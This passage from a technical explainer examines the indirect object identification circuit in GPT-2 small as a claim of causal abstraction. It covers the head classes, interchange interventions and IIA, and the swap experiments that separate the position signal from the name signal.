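# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, read as a claim of causal abstraction

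## The task, the network and the 26 heads

The indirect object identification circuit is a set of 26 attention heads, which are small components of the language model GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads are mainly responsible for the model completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" and not "John". The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. In this field, a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that performs a particular task.

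Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Its basic test is to swap part of the network's internal state between two prompts and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Wang and colleagues supported their account with other tests, some closely related to this one, so it is unclear how much of the account would meet the stricter standard of causal abstraction.

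The circuit is still a standard test case. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) calls the task a canonical benchmark. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.1 recited most of the heads and their roles from memory when asked about the circuit.

### The sentence and its labels

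In the example, Mary is the indirect object (IO), the name that appears once and the right answer. John is the subject (S) and appears twice. S1 is the position of the first "John", and S2 is the position of the second. S1+1 is the position just after S1, which here holds "went". END is the position of the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

Wang and colleagues generated their IOI prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots at random from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 places and objects. Most of the templates describe a gift, but two end with one person speaking to the other ("Afterwards John said to"). Each template comes in two name orders. With the missing answer included, the names in the example are Mary, John, John, Mary, which is the order ABBA. If the sentence opens with "When John and Mary" instead, the order is BABA. For comparison, they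 also filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". These ABC prompts have no single right answer.

### Inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with 124 million parameters. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token position, the network keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector starts as the sum of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its position. Every later component computes something from the stream ("reads" it) and adds the result back in ("writes" to it), so a head in layer 9 can use the output of a head in layer 3.

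GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP, which makes 144 heads in all. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At the receiving position *i* a head computes a query vector; at *i* and every earlier position *j* it computes a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much weight the head puts on each position, and the head then adds a weighted mix of the values to the stream at *i*:

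aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √64)

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, 64 is the length of the query and key vectors, and W_O is a matrix of learned weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate matrices determine where a head attends and what information it takes from there. A head that puts all its weight on "John" may be copying the name, its position, or something else that an earlier layer wrote there. This design also lets an earlier head influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

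The MLP layers are small feed-forward networks that transform the vector at each position separately. A layer norm rescales the vector before each attention or MLP layer reads it. Finally, the network converts the vector at END into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Choosing between two names, and predicting one

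Wang and colleagues scored the model mainly by its logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Across 100,000 IOI prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, and IO had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of IO was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to the other tokens in its vocabulary.

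Reruns of the two-name comparison agree with the original. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a mean logit difference of 3.73, and IO had the higher logit on every prompt in its sample. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, a little under 1%.

The model succeeds less often when it has to produce the name itself. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let it continue 300 prompts built on four templates and counted a success only when the first word was IO. It succeeded on 79.7%. About two thirds of the failures came from prompts whose object was "the keys", where the model failed on 42 of 45, compared with 19 of the other 255. This scoring counts "John" and any other wrong word alike as failures, so the figure does not contradict the 99.3%.

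The logit difference also limits what the search for a circuit could find. A component that raises the logits of both names equally makes a name more likely after "to" but leaves the difference unchanged. The circuit therefore explains only how GPT-2 small favors Mary over John, given that it predicts one of them.

### The seven classes of heads

The analysis uses two kinds of experiment throughout. In activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experimenter runs the network on one prompt, saves an internal value, and substitutes it for the corresponding value during a run on another prompt. If the output changes, the saved value carried information that differs between the two prompts and that the answer depends on. In ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or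 replacing it with an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues used the average over ABC prompts from the same template, which removes the information about which name is repeated and keeps the grammar.

They used these tools and a study of attention patterns to sort the heads into seven classes, listed here in the order information passes through them.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends to | What it writes, according to Wang and colleagues |
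|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | information about the token just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | that the token is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | the same, by a different route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | which name and which position to avoid |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | the name, raising its logit |
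| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | the name, lowering its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | a name, mostly when the Name Movers are out of action |

Information that "John" is repeated reaches S2 by two routes. The Duplicate Token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. The other route starts at "went", where the Previous Token heads record that "John" came just before. At the second "John", the Induction heads match that record and attend to "went". Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads in tiny transformers, where, having seen A followed by B, they predict B at the next A. In the IOI circuit they instead point back to S1, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

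Some of these labels also describe what the heads do outside the task. On random tokens repeated twice, 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model. On the same sequences, 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three heads for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. The evidence is weaker for the other three early heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" because their attention spreads over other tokens, and 0.10 did not stand out in the random-token test. The researchers included all three in the circuit because they affect the keys of the S-Inhibition heads.

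The S-Inhibition heads move the result to END. On average they put 0.51 of their attention on S2, and their output changes the queries of the Name Movers, which then attend less to "John". This output contains a position signal (where S1 stands) and a token signal (which name S is).

The Name Movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO and copy the name to the output. To test the copying directly, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the matrices that a Name Mover applies to whatever it attends to, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is probably the best-supported description in the list, since it rests on the heads' weights as well as their attention.

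For the Negative Name Movers, the same test with the sign reversed gave 98% against 12%. In 2022 it was unclear why a model would contain heads that lower the logit of the right answer, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that when earlier layers already predict a token that occurs in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. On an IOI prompt, earlier layers predict "Mary", so the head lowers the right answer through the same operation it routinely performs on web text.

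Unlike the other classes, the Backup Name Movers are grouped by their effect after an ablation. They push the answer towards IO once the three Name Movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues call the cut-off for membership, an effect above 2%, arbitrary. Before the ablation, the heads behave differently from one another. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 look like weak Name Movers, while 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both. Head 11.2 favours S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers that name's logit.

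Haklay and colleagues independently checked the sorting, using 18 of the heads in six classes. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. They measured this change for every pair and used the results to compute how much closer the heads are to their own class than to the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published classes scored 0.21 and random groupings about −0.28, so the classes are far better than chance but not sharply separated.

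### The algorithm, and three kinds of claim

Wang and colleagues sum up the circuit as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They pair the steps with the Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads. The first step matches poorly, because the Duplicate Token heads detect repetition, which step 2 needs, and no class in the table finds names. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) partly explains how the network finds them. It identifies the directions in the residual stream that Name Mover 9.9 uses to recognise IO. Those directions separate names cleanly from other words, and the components that write along them at the IO position are very early in the network. The Negative and Backup Name Movers, ten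 of the 26 heads, correspond to no step.

The account as a whole makes three kinds of claim, and the evidence for each is different.

The claims of importance are that these 26 heads matter for the task and that the rest of the model's 144 heads matter little. The circuit includes each head only at the token positions where it does its work, so it contains only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The evidence comes from ablation, and three scores measure how well the circuit stands in for the full model.

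Some claims are about the route by which one class of heads affects another. One such claim is that the Induction heads affect the answer through the values of the S-Inhibition heads. The evidence for these claims comes from path patching, a form of activation patching that limits the change to chosen connections.

Some claims are about the content a head passes on, such as a name, a position, or the fact that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues based these claims on attention patterns, the copying test, and patches from prompts in which they had changed only the names or only their order.

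Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. If ablating head 5.5 lowers the logit difference, the head is important, but the result would be the same whether the head delivers the position of S1, the name "John", or only a signal that some token has occurred twice. Only claims about content mention the things the algorithm is about, such as the repeated name. They are also the hardest to infer from an attention pattern. The S-Inhibition heads, for example, attend to S2, but part of the information they carry is the position of S1, which earlier heads wrote at S2.

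### Parts without an explanation

Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers, the layer norms or the embeddings in any of their tests of the circuit. When they ran "the circuit" by itself, they ablated only attention heads and kept all 12 MLP layers working. They therefore tested the 26 heads together with the MLP layers, which have no role in the algorithm.

Wang and colleagues also studied the MLP layers separately. Ablating the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference, while ablating any single later one does little. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found the same pattern after further training on the task. The first layer's effect is fairly easy to explain, because the layer works as an extension of the token embedding. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective embedding. The later layers are more of a problem.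 When Wang and colleagues ablated all of them together, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model on average favoured John. These layers may jointly compute something the task needs, with enough redundancy to hide the loss of any one. Alternatively, removing 11 layers at once may give the heads inputs unlike any that occurred in training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Wang and colleagues left the question to future work.

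They also could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to S2. A head's queries and keys determine what it attends to, and with path patching they found several heads that affect the keys but none that significantly affects the queries. Franco and Crovella used the weights to split each attention score into 64 additive terms, kept the few large ones, and looked for earlier heads that write along the corresponding directions. For S-Inhibition head 8.6, about six terms recur whenever the head attends strongly to one token. One of the heads that feed it is 2.8, which attends to the verb of giving and is not among the 26.

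Franco and colleagues applied a refined version of the method to one prompt at a time. The traces for GPT-2 small fall into two clearly separate groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA, although the three-step algorithm treats both name orders alike. Name Mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives markedly different signals at END. In the BABA trace, IO carries a feature that an automatic labelling procedure describes as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 finds the name by matching that feature. This cannot work for ABBA, where IO comes first, and there the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The labels come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive, but the split between the two groups does not depend on them.

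## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

GPT-2 small and the three-step algorithm give the same answer on almost every IOI prompt. This is weak evidence that the network carries out the three steps, because other procedures would give the same answers. The swap test of causal abstraction is harder to pass. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory around this test and proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

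### Causal models

The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and rules that compute the variables from one another. In the models here, no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so the inputs determine the values of all the other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

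*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The algorithm takes two inputs, P and Q, each true or false. It copies P into a variable V₁ and Q into V₂, then outputs "true" if V₁ and V₂ are both true, and "false" otherwise. On the input (false, true) it outputs "false". If someone intervenes on that run and sets V₁ to true, the output becomes "true".

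A neural network is already a causal model, with activations as its variables and rules that follow from its weights. In that sense researchers know every causal fact about GPT-2 small, but the facts are millions of numbers that explain little to a reader. Researchers are therefore looking for a high-level model, which is a much smaller causal model with variables that a person can understand, such as "the repeated name".

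The network in the example has two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false), two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The network is right on all four possible inputs, so its ordinary accuracy is perfect.

### Alignment and the abstraction condition

An alignment assigns each variable of the high-level model its own group of network parts, with no part in two groups, and a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. For GPT-2 small, one could assign the four S-Inhibition heads at END to the variable "repeated name". These heads have many different activations on prompts where "John" appears twice, and the function would translate all of them to the value "John".

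An alignment can leave some parts of the network unassigned to any high-level variable, and those parts still run during the test. If an alignment leaves out the MLP layers, whatever they do counts as part of how one high-level variable affects the next, so the omission does not imply that those layers are unimportant.

The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network N under an alignment if the following holds for every intervention i that the alignment can translate:

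τ(N under i) = H under ω(i)

Here τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the high-level model, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model. Intervening on the network, running it and then reading off the high-level values (the left side) must give the same result as making the matching intervention in the high-level model and running that (the right side).

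Researchers usually test the condition with interchange interventions. They run the network on one prompt, the base, with some part of the network set to the value it has on another prompt, the source. This is called activation patching. They do the same with the corresponding variable in the high-level model.

In the small example, suppose that h₁ corresponds to V₁ and h₂ to V₂. The base input is (false, true), the source input is (true, true), and we replace the first variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. In the algorithm, V₁ is true from the source and V₂ is true from the base, so the output is "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the network under this alignment, even though the network is correct on every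 real input.

The test fails here because of the alignment. Each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, because the weights rotate them by 20 degrees. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back and assign V₁ and V₂ to the new coordinates, every swap matches the algorithm. A failed test is therefore evidence against an algorithm and an alignment together, and the same algorithm might pass with a different alignment. The choice of alignment still has to be restricted, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network fits any algorithm when alignments are unrestricted.

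### Interventions that real prompts can produce

An experimenter can set an activation to any number, including one that no input produces. Across the network's four inputs, h₁ takes only the values 0, −0.34, 0.94 and 0.60, but Geiger and colleagues also show that setting it to 1.34 makes the network's output on the base input (false, true) positive. It is unclear what the matching intervention in the algorithm would be, since nothing establishes which value of V₁ an h₁ of 1.34 stands for.

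The 2025 theory handles this by building the translation from real inputs. Each activation the network produces on a prompt translates to the high-level variable's value on the same prompt. Activations that never occur have no translation, and the test excludes them. If two prompts produce the same activation but different high-level values, that activation has no single translation, so the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

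Sutter and colleagues call the permitted changes input-restricted interventions. These also include values that arise when an earlier swap is in place. The restriction weakens the claim, because a high-level model that passes may not describe how the network behaves in states that no prompt produces. Activation steering provides a good reason to accept this limit. Suppose that some vector inside the network is the same for every prompt. Adding something to it, as activation steering does, may change the output. An interchange intervention on the vector would do nothing, because the source and base values are identical. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering can show how to control a network without showing how the network reasons.

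### Exact and approximate abstraction

Exact abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree under every permitted intervention. Geiger and colleagues could check all of them for a small network they built by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

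Such a check is out of the question for GPT-2 small. The 15 IOI templates, two name orders and 100 names alone give 297,000 prompts, and so about 88 billion pairs of base and source. Trained networks also rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore use a sample of pairs, D, and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ₍b,s₎∈D 1[N_X←s(b) = H_X←s(b)]

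N_X←s(b) is the network's output on base b when the parts assigned to variable X are set to the values they take on source s. H_X←s(b) is the high-level model's output after the same swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of swaps for which they agree. When every source is identical to its base, the swap changes nothing and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy.

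In the small example, h₁ passes on 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, which gives an IIA of 94%. The one failure is the swap worked out above. A network that always answered "false" would score 75% on the same pairs, because the algorithm predicts "true" after only four of the swaps. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial network would score.

IIA is one way to measure approximate abstraction. In the general definition, the experimenter chooses how to compare two outputs, which interventions to sample, and how to combine the results. For example, the experimenter could compare logits instead of names, or report the worst case instead of the average.

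The choice of prompts can change the conclusion. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for a "carry the one" variable in the language model Llama-3.1 8B as it added two-digit numbers. They seemed to find it in the middle layers when they used pairs of sums that differed in whether the ones digits produced a carry. But in those pairs, the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did. On random pairs, where the two could vary separately, the alignment failed completely, probably because the swaps had transferred the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry.

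Even a perfect IIA does not show how a network stores a variable. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. They found an internal state that, with an IIA of 100%, behaved exactly like a variable for the relation between the two words (for example, that every dog is a mammal). Further analysis showed that this state consisted of separate representations of the two words. It determined the answer just as the relation would, but the network had not yet computed the relation at that point.

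Interchange tests are now common enough to be used in public competitions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one in which entrants submit a location in a network and a way of separating a concept from the other information there. The organisers then intervene on the concept and measure whether the output changes as expected.

### Three causal models of the IOI algorithm

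The three-step algorithm of Wang and colleagues is not yet a causal model because it does not specify the variable that carries information from step 2 to step 3. Step 3 depends on that information because it outputs the name that remains after step 2 drops the repeated one.

Taken literally, step 2 passes on the list of remaining names, which is just "Mary". The variable would then already contain the answer, and step 3 would have nothing left to do. This reading also fits the circuit poorly. Wang and colleagues paired step 2 with the S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the second "John", and it is the Name Movers that fetch "Mary" from the prompt. The variable should therefore contain information about John, the name to avoid. That leaves at least three candidates:

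- **The name model.** The variable is the repeated name, here "John". The last rule outputs whichever of the first two names is different from it.
- **The position model.** The variable is the slot, first or second, where the repeated name first stood. Here it is the second slot. The last rule outputs the name in the other slot.
- **The mixed model.** Both variables exist, and each pushes the logit difference up or down by a fixed amount.

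In all three models, the last rule takes the first two names directly from the prompt. The name model corresponds to a network that uses only the token signal from the S-Inhibition heads, and the position model corresponds to one that uses only the position signal.

Sutter and colleagues tested the position model on the Pythia family of language models, calling it the ABAB-ABBA algorithm. Its only intermediate variable records which of the two name orders the sentence has, which is equivalent to recording the slot of the repeated name.

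Mueller and colleagues wrote down a version of the mixed model for GPT-2 small, with weights that they fitted to the network's responses to swaps:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 p + 0.768 n

The position term p is +1 if the swapped-in slot matches the one in the base prompt, and −1 if it is the other slot. The name term n is +1 if the swapped-in name is the one the base prompt repeats, and −1 if it is the other name. With no swap, both terms are +1 and the predicted logit difference is 2.82. The position term has about 2.6 times the weight of the name term.

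### One swap, different predictions

The base prompt is the usual example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The source prompt has the first two names reversed: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". All three models output "Mary" on both prompts, as does GPT-2 small.

The swap runs the base prompt with the intermediate variable set to its value from the source. In the name model, the variable is "John" on both prompts, so the output is still "Mary". In the position model, the variable is "second" on the base and "first" on the source. After the swap, the last rule excludes the name in the first slot of the base prompt, "Mary", and outputs "John". In the mixed model, p changes to −1 while n stays at +1. The predicted logit difference is 0.048 − 2.005 + 0.768 = −1.19, so the logit for "John" is modestly higher.

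The same experiment on GPT-2 small replaces the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads at END with their outputs on the source prompt. "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts. If the network nevertheless gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary" after the replacement, the name model is wrong for this alignment.

Another test uses a source with unrelated names: "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The repeated name, "Tom", first appears in the first slot, so the position model predicts that the network will avoid "Mary" and output "John". The name model makes no prediction, because its variable is now "Tom" and both "Mary" and "John" differ from "Tom". It could be extended, for instance made to choose at random, but no natural extension would favour "John" just because the source repeats its first name.

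The table gives the predictions for these swaps and two others. The base prompt is the same throughout.

| Names in the source, in order | Name model | Position model | Mixed model (logit difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (no change) | Mary | Mary | Mary (2.82) |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | John | John (−1.19) |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Mary | Mary (1.29) |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | John | John (−2.73) |
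| Tom, Anna, Tom | no answer | John | John (−1.96) |

Mueller and colleagues leave new names out of their version of the mixed model. The last row sets the name term to zero, as Wang and colleagues did.

These models give the same answer on every IOI prompt, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. They differ only in how they respond to interventions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

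Interchange interventions separate the three models, but IIA on the winning name is not enough to tell all of them apart. The position model and the mixed model predict the same winner in every row of the table, because position has the larger weight in the mixed model. They differ in the size of the logit difference. Only the slot matters in the position model, so the second and fourth rows should have the same value, while the mixed model gives −1.19 and −2.73. Mueller and colleagues therefore score this task by the squared error of the predicted logit difference, although they use IIA for every other task in the benchmark.

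The swaps also cannot distinguish some hypotheses. The position model records a slot, but a variable for the distance in tokens from S2 back to S1 would make the same predictions when base and source share a template. Distinguishing the two would require prompts where the distance changes and the slot does not. Swapping all four heads at once changes the name and position variables together, so it tests whether the pair has the predicted joint effect but cannot show that the network stores them separately.

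### What the theory claims to unify

Geiger and colleagues argue that most methods in mechanistic interpretability are special cases of causal abstraction. Each method tests some high-level model, but many of these models contain far less than the three above. The simplest has only an input and an output. Measuring accuracy tests a model of this kind, so it cannot detect differences in the steps between input and output.

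Activation patching usually means an interchange intervention, although some researchers also use the term for ablations. A common use is mediation analysis, which measures how much of the effect of changing the prompt passes through a given part of the network. The experimenter first changes the whole prompt and measures the total effect on the output. Then they restore the original prompt, patch only the chosen part, and measure the indirect effect. If the two effects are always equal, the high-level model is a chain from the prompt to the chosen part to the answer.

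The S-Inhibition heads could not pass this test on prompts with unrelated names. Changing the names in the whole prompt from Mary and John to Tom and Anna changes the answer to "Anna", but if only the S-Inhibition heads are patched, the Name Movers can still copy only "Mary" or "John". The name, position and mixed models all allow for this, because their last rule uses the prompt as well as the intermediate variable. Mediation analysis also does not identify what information the tested part carries. The middle variable of the chain has raw activations as its values, so a perfect result would show only that information passes through the part.

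In causal abstraction terms, path patching is a recursive interchange intervention, in which one swap supplies the value for another. To test whether an Induction head affects the S-Inhibition heads, the experimenter records the Induction head's output on the source prompt, inserts it into a run on the base prompt with the other chosen parts frozen at their base values, and records what the S-Inhibition heads compute. The experimenter then reruns the base prompt, setting only the S-Inhibition heads to their recorded values. Any change in the answer must have come through the connection between them and the Induction head. To make a claim about what information the heads carry, one would also need a high-level model with a variable for each of the two classes of heads and a prediction for each swap.

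Ablation fits causal abstraction less naturally, because an average activation may never occur on a real prompt. Geiger and colleagues represent ablation with a high-level model that has a prompt, an answer and a switch. The answer is the network's normal output when the switch is off, and the degraded behaviour that the experimenter expects from the ablation when it is on. If the network does degrade in that way, the high-level model is an exact abstraction, but not a very informative one, because the switch represents only whether someone ablated the part. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that ablation can test whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

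Circuit analysis has the same form. The switch records whether the experimenter has cut the connections outside the circuit, and the high-level model predicts that the behaviour survives. The claim that the 26 heads are enough for the IOI task can therefore count as a claim of causal abstraction, but its high-level model has no variable for a name or a slot. The claim would be equally true of a network that followed the name model and one that followed the position model. Joshi and colleagues add that this evidence does not even identify a unique location for the circuit. An ablation establishes an effect only for the particular ablation used, and another set of components might pass the same test.

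Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, comes closer to testing content. The researcher writes a high-level model, assigns parts of the network to its variables, and then replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other prompts. For a part assigned to a variable, the replacement comes from a random prompt on which that variable has the same value. For connections that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

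Scrubbing would test the name model by replacing the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts that repeat "John", regardless of whether "John" is the first or second name mentioned. If the network relies on position, about half of these replacements would push it towards the wrong name and its performance would fall, so scrubbing can reject the name model.

Causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model and uses it only to select the replacement prompts. Geiger and colleagues therefore represent causal scrubbing with the same switch as circuit analysis. The method tests whether the answer stays the same when a variable keeps its value, but not whether the answer changes correctly when the variable takes a new one. A head that does nothing could be given any label in the hypothesis without lowering the score. An interchange intervention would reveal the false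 label when the high-level model predicted a different answer but the network's answer did not change.

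## Swapping the position and name signals

The four S-Inhibition heads write at END, and their output steers the Name Movers away from "John". In an appendix, Wang and colleagues replaced this output with the output of the same four heads on a different prompt, let the rest of the network run, and measured the logit difference. This is an interchange intervention, though the original paper doesn't call it one, and it comes closer to a test of causal abstraction than any other evidence in that paper.

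They patched all four heads at once and recomputed every later component. Most of their other experiments use path patching, which ignores interactions between heads of the same class. Path patching would have distorted this result, because the later Name Movers, the Backup Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers respond to what earlier heads of these classes write. Because they recomputed the later components, the measured effect includes those responses, as the abstraction condition requires.

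### Six kinds of source prompt

The aim was to change the position signal and the token signal separately. Since the experimenters swapped whole head outputs, they could do this only by choosing source prompts in which one signal differs from the base and the other does not. They built these from three changes to an IOI prompt:

- **Random names.** New names replace both old ones, in the same places. The token signal then has nothing to do with Mary or John, while the position signal stays as it was.
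- **IO and S1 exchanged.** The first two names change places. John is still the repeated name, but he now first appears in the other slot, so the position signal is inverted.
- **IO in place of S2.** Mary becomes the person who acts in the second half of the sentence. She is now the repeated name, and her first appearance is in her own slot, so both signals are inverted.

Combining these changes pairs each position signal (original or inverted) with each token signal (original, random or inverted). The base prompt in the table is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the last column shows the average logit difference after the swap.

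| Names in the source, in order | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (no change) | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna, Tom, Tom | original | random | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Tom, Anna, Tom | inverted | random | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

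### What the three models predicted

The name model's predictions don't match the network's output. The model predicts "Mary" whenever the source repeats "John", but after the swap from "John, Mary, John" the network scores "John" higher on average. It predicts "John" whenever the source repeats "Mary", but after the swap from "John, Mary, Mary" the network still scores "Mary" higher. For random names the model makes no prediction, but the network scores one name clearly higher than the other, and which name scores higher depends on the position signal.

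The position model gets the sign of the logit difference right in all six rows. It gets the sizes wrong because it has no variable for the name, so it predicts the same value in all three rows that share a position signal. Inverting the token signal halves the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77 when position is original, but more than triples its size, from −0.99 to −3.16, when position is inverted. At −0.99, "John" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Mary", and at −3.16 it is about 24 times as probable.

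Only the mixed model allows for both effects. This matters for the three-step algorithm because its second step is about names, while the S-Inhibition heads mostly signal which position the Name Movers should avoid. Wang and colleagues compare this to passing a pointer, which in programming is a record of where something is stored. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) therefore restates the algorithm so that the network detects both the position and the identity of the repeated name, then uses both to keep the Name Movers from attending to it. Position has two values, depending on which of the two names comes first.

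Wang and colleagues also measured the Name Movers' attention, because the output alone would not show that the swap works through it. When both signals are inverted, the Name Movers attend to S1 and copy "John". On average, the two signals account for the whole difference in attention between IO and S1. The high-level models do not include attention, so this is evidence for the proposed mechanism beyond what the logit differences provide.

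### How well the two effects add up

Wang and colleagues summarise the six results in one formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 n

In the mixed model, p is the position term and n is the name term, which is 0 when the names are random. The reported mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The predictions and residuals (measured minus predicted values) below are calculated from the published averages.

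| Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 | +0.25 |
| original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 | +0.14 |
| original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | +0.45 |
| inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 | +0.33 |
| inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 | +0.35 |
| inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | +0.14 |

All six residuals are positive, with a mean of 0.28. The formula has no constant term, so it predicts a logit difference of zero between the two names when both signals are absent. The residuals suggest that the difference would instead slightly favour IO. Adding a constant of 0.28 leaves the two weights unchanged and reduces the mean error from 0.28 to 0.10, about 3% of the normal logit difference.

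A constant like this would arise if some information about the right answer reached the output without passing through the four swapped heads. That information would still come from the base prompt, so it would favour "Mary" in every row. The network may have such a pathway, since Makelov and colleagues found that the queries of Name Mover 10.0 represent the IO name as well as the two signals about S. But six averages are weak evidence for it, and the constant that Mueller and colleagues fitted for their benchmark, on different prompts, is only 0.048.

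The results fit the additive form well. If the signals add, inverting the name signal should lower the logit difference by the same amount whatever the position signal is. The drops are 1.78 in one position condition and 2.17 in the other. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 and 4.93 in the three name conditions. Position accounts for 89% of the variance among the six averages, the name for almost all the rest, and departures from additivity for 0.2%.

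So the network uses two separate signals, position and name, to determine which name to avoid, and each shifts the answer by a roughly fixed amount. On a real IOI prompt, both signals always indicate the same name. They conflict only after a swap, and then the position signal has the larger effect.

### Why count errors in logits

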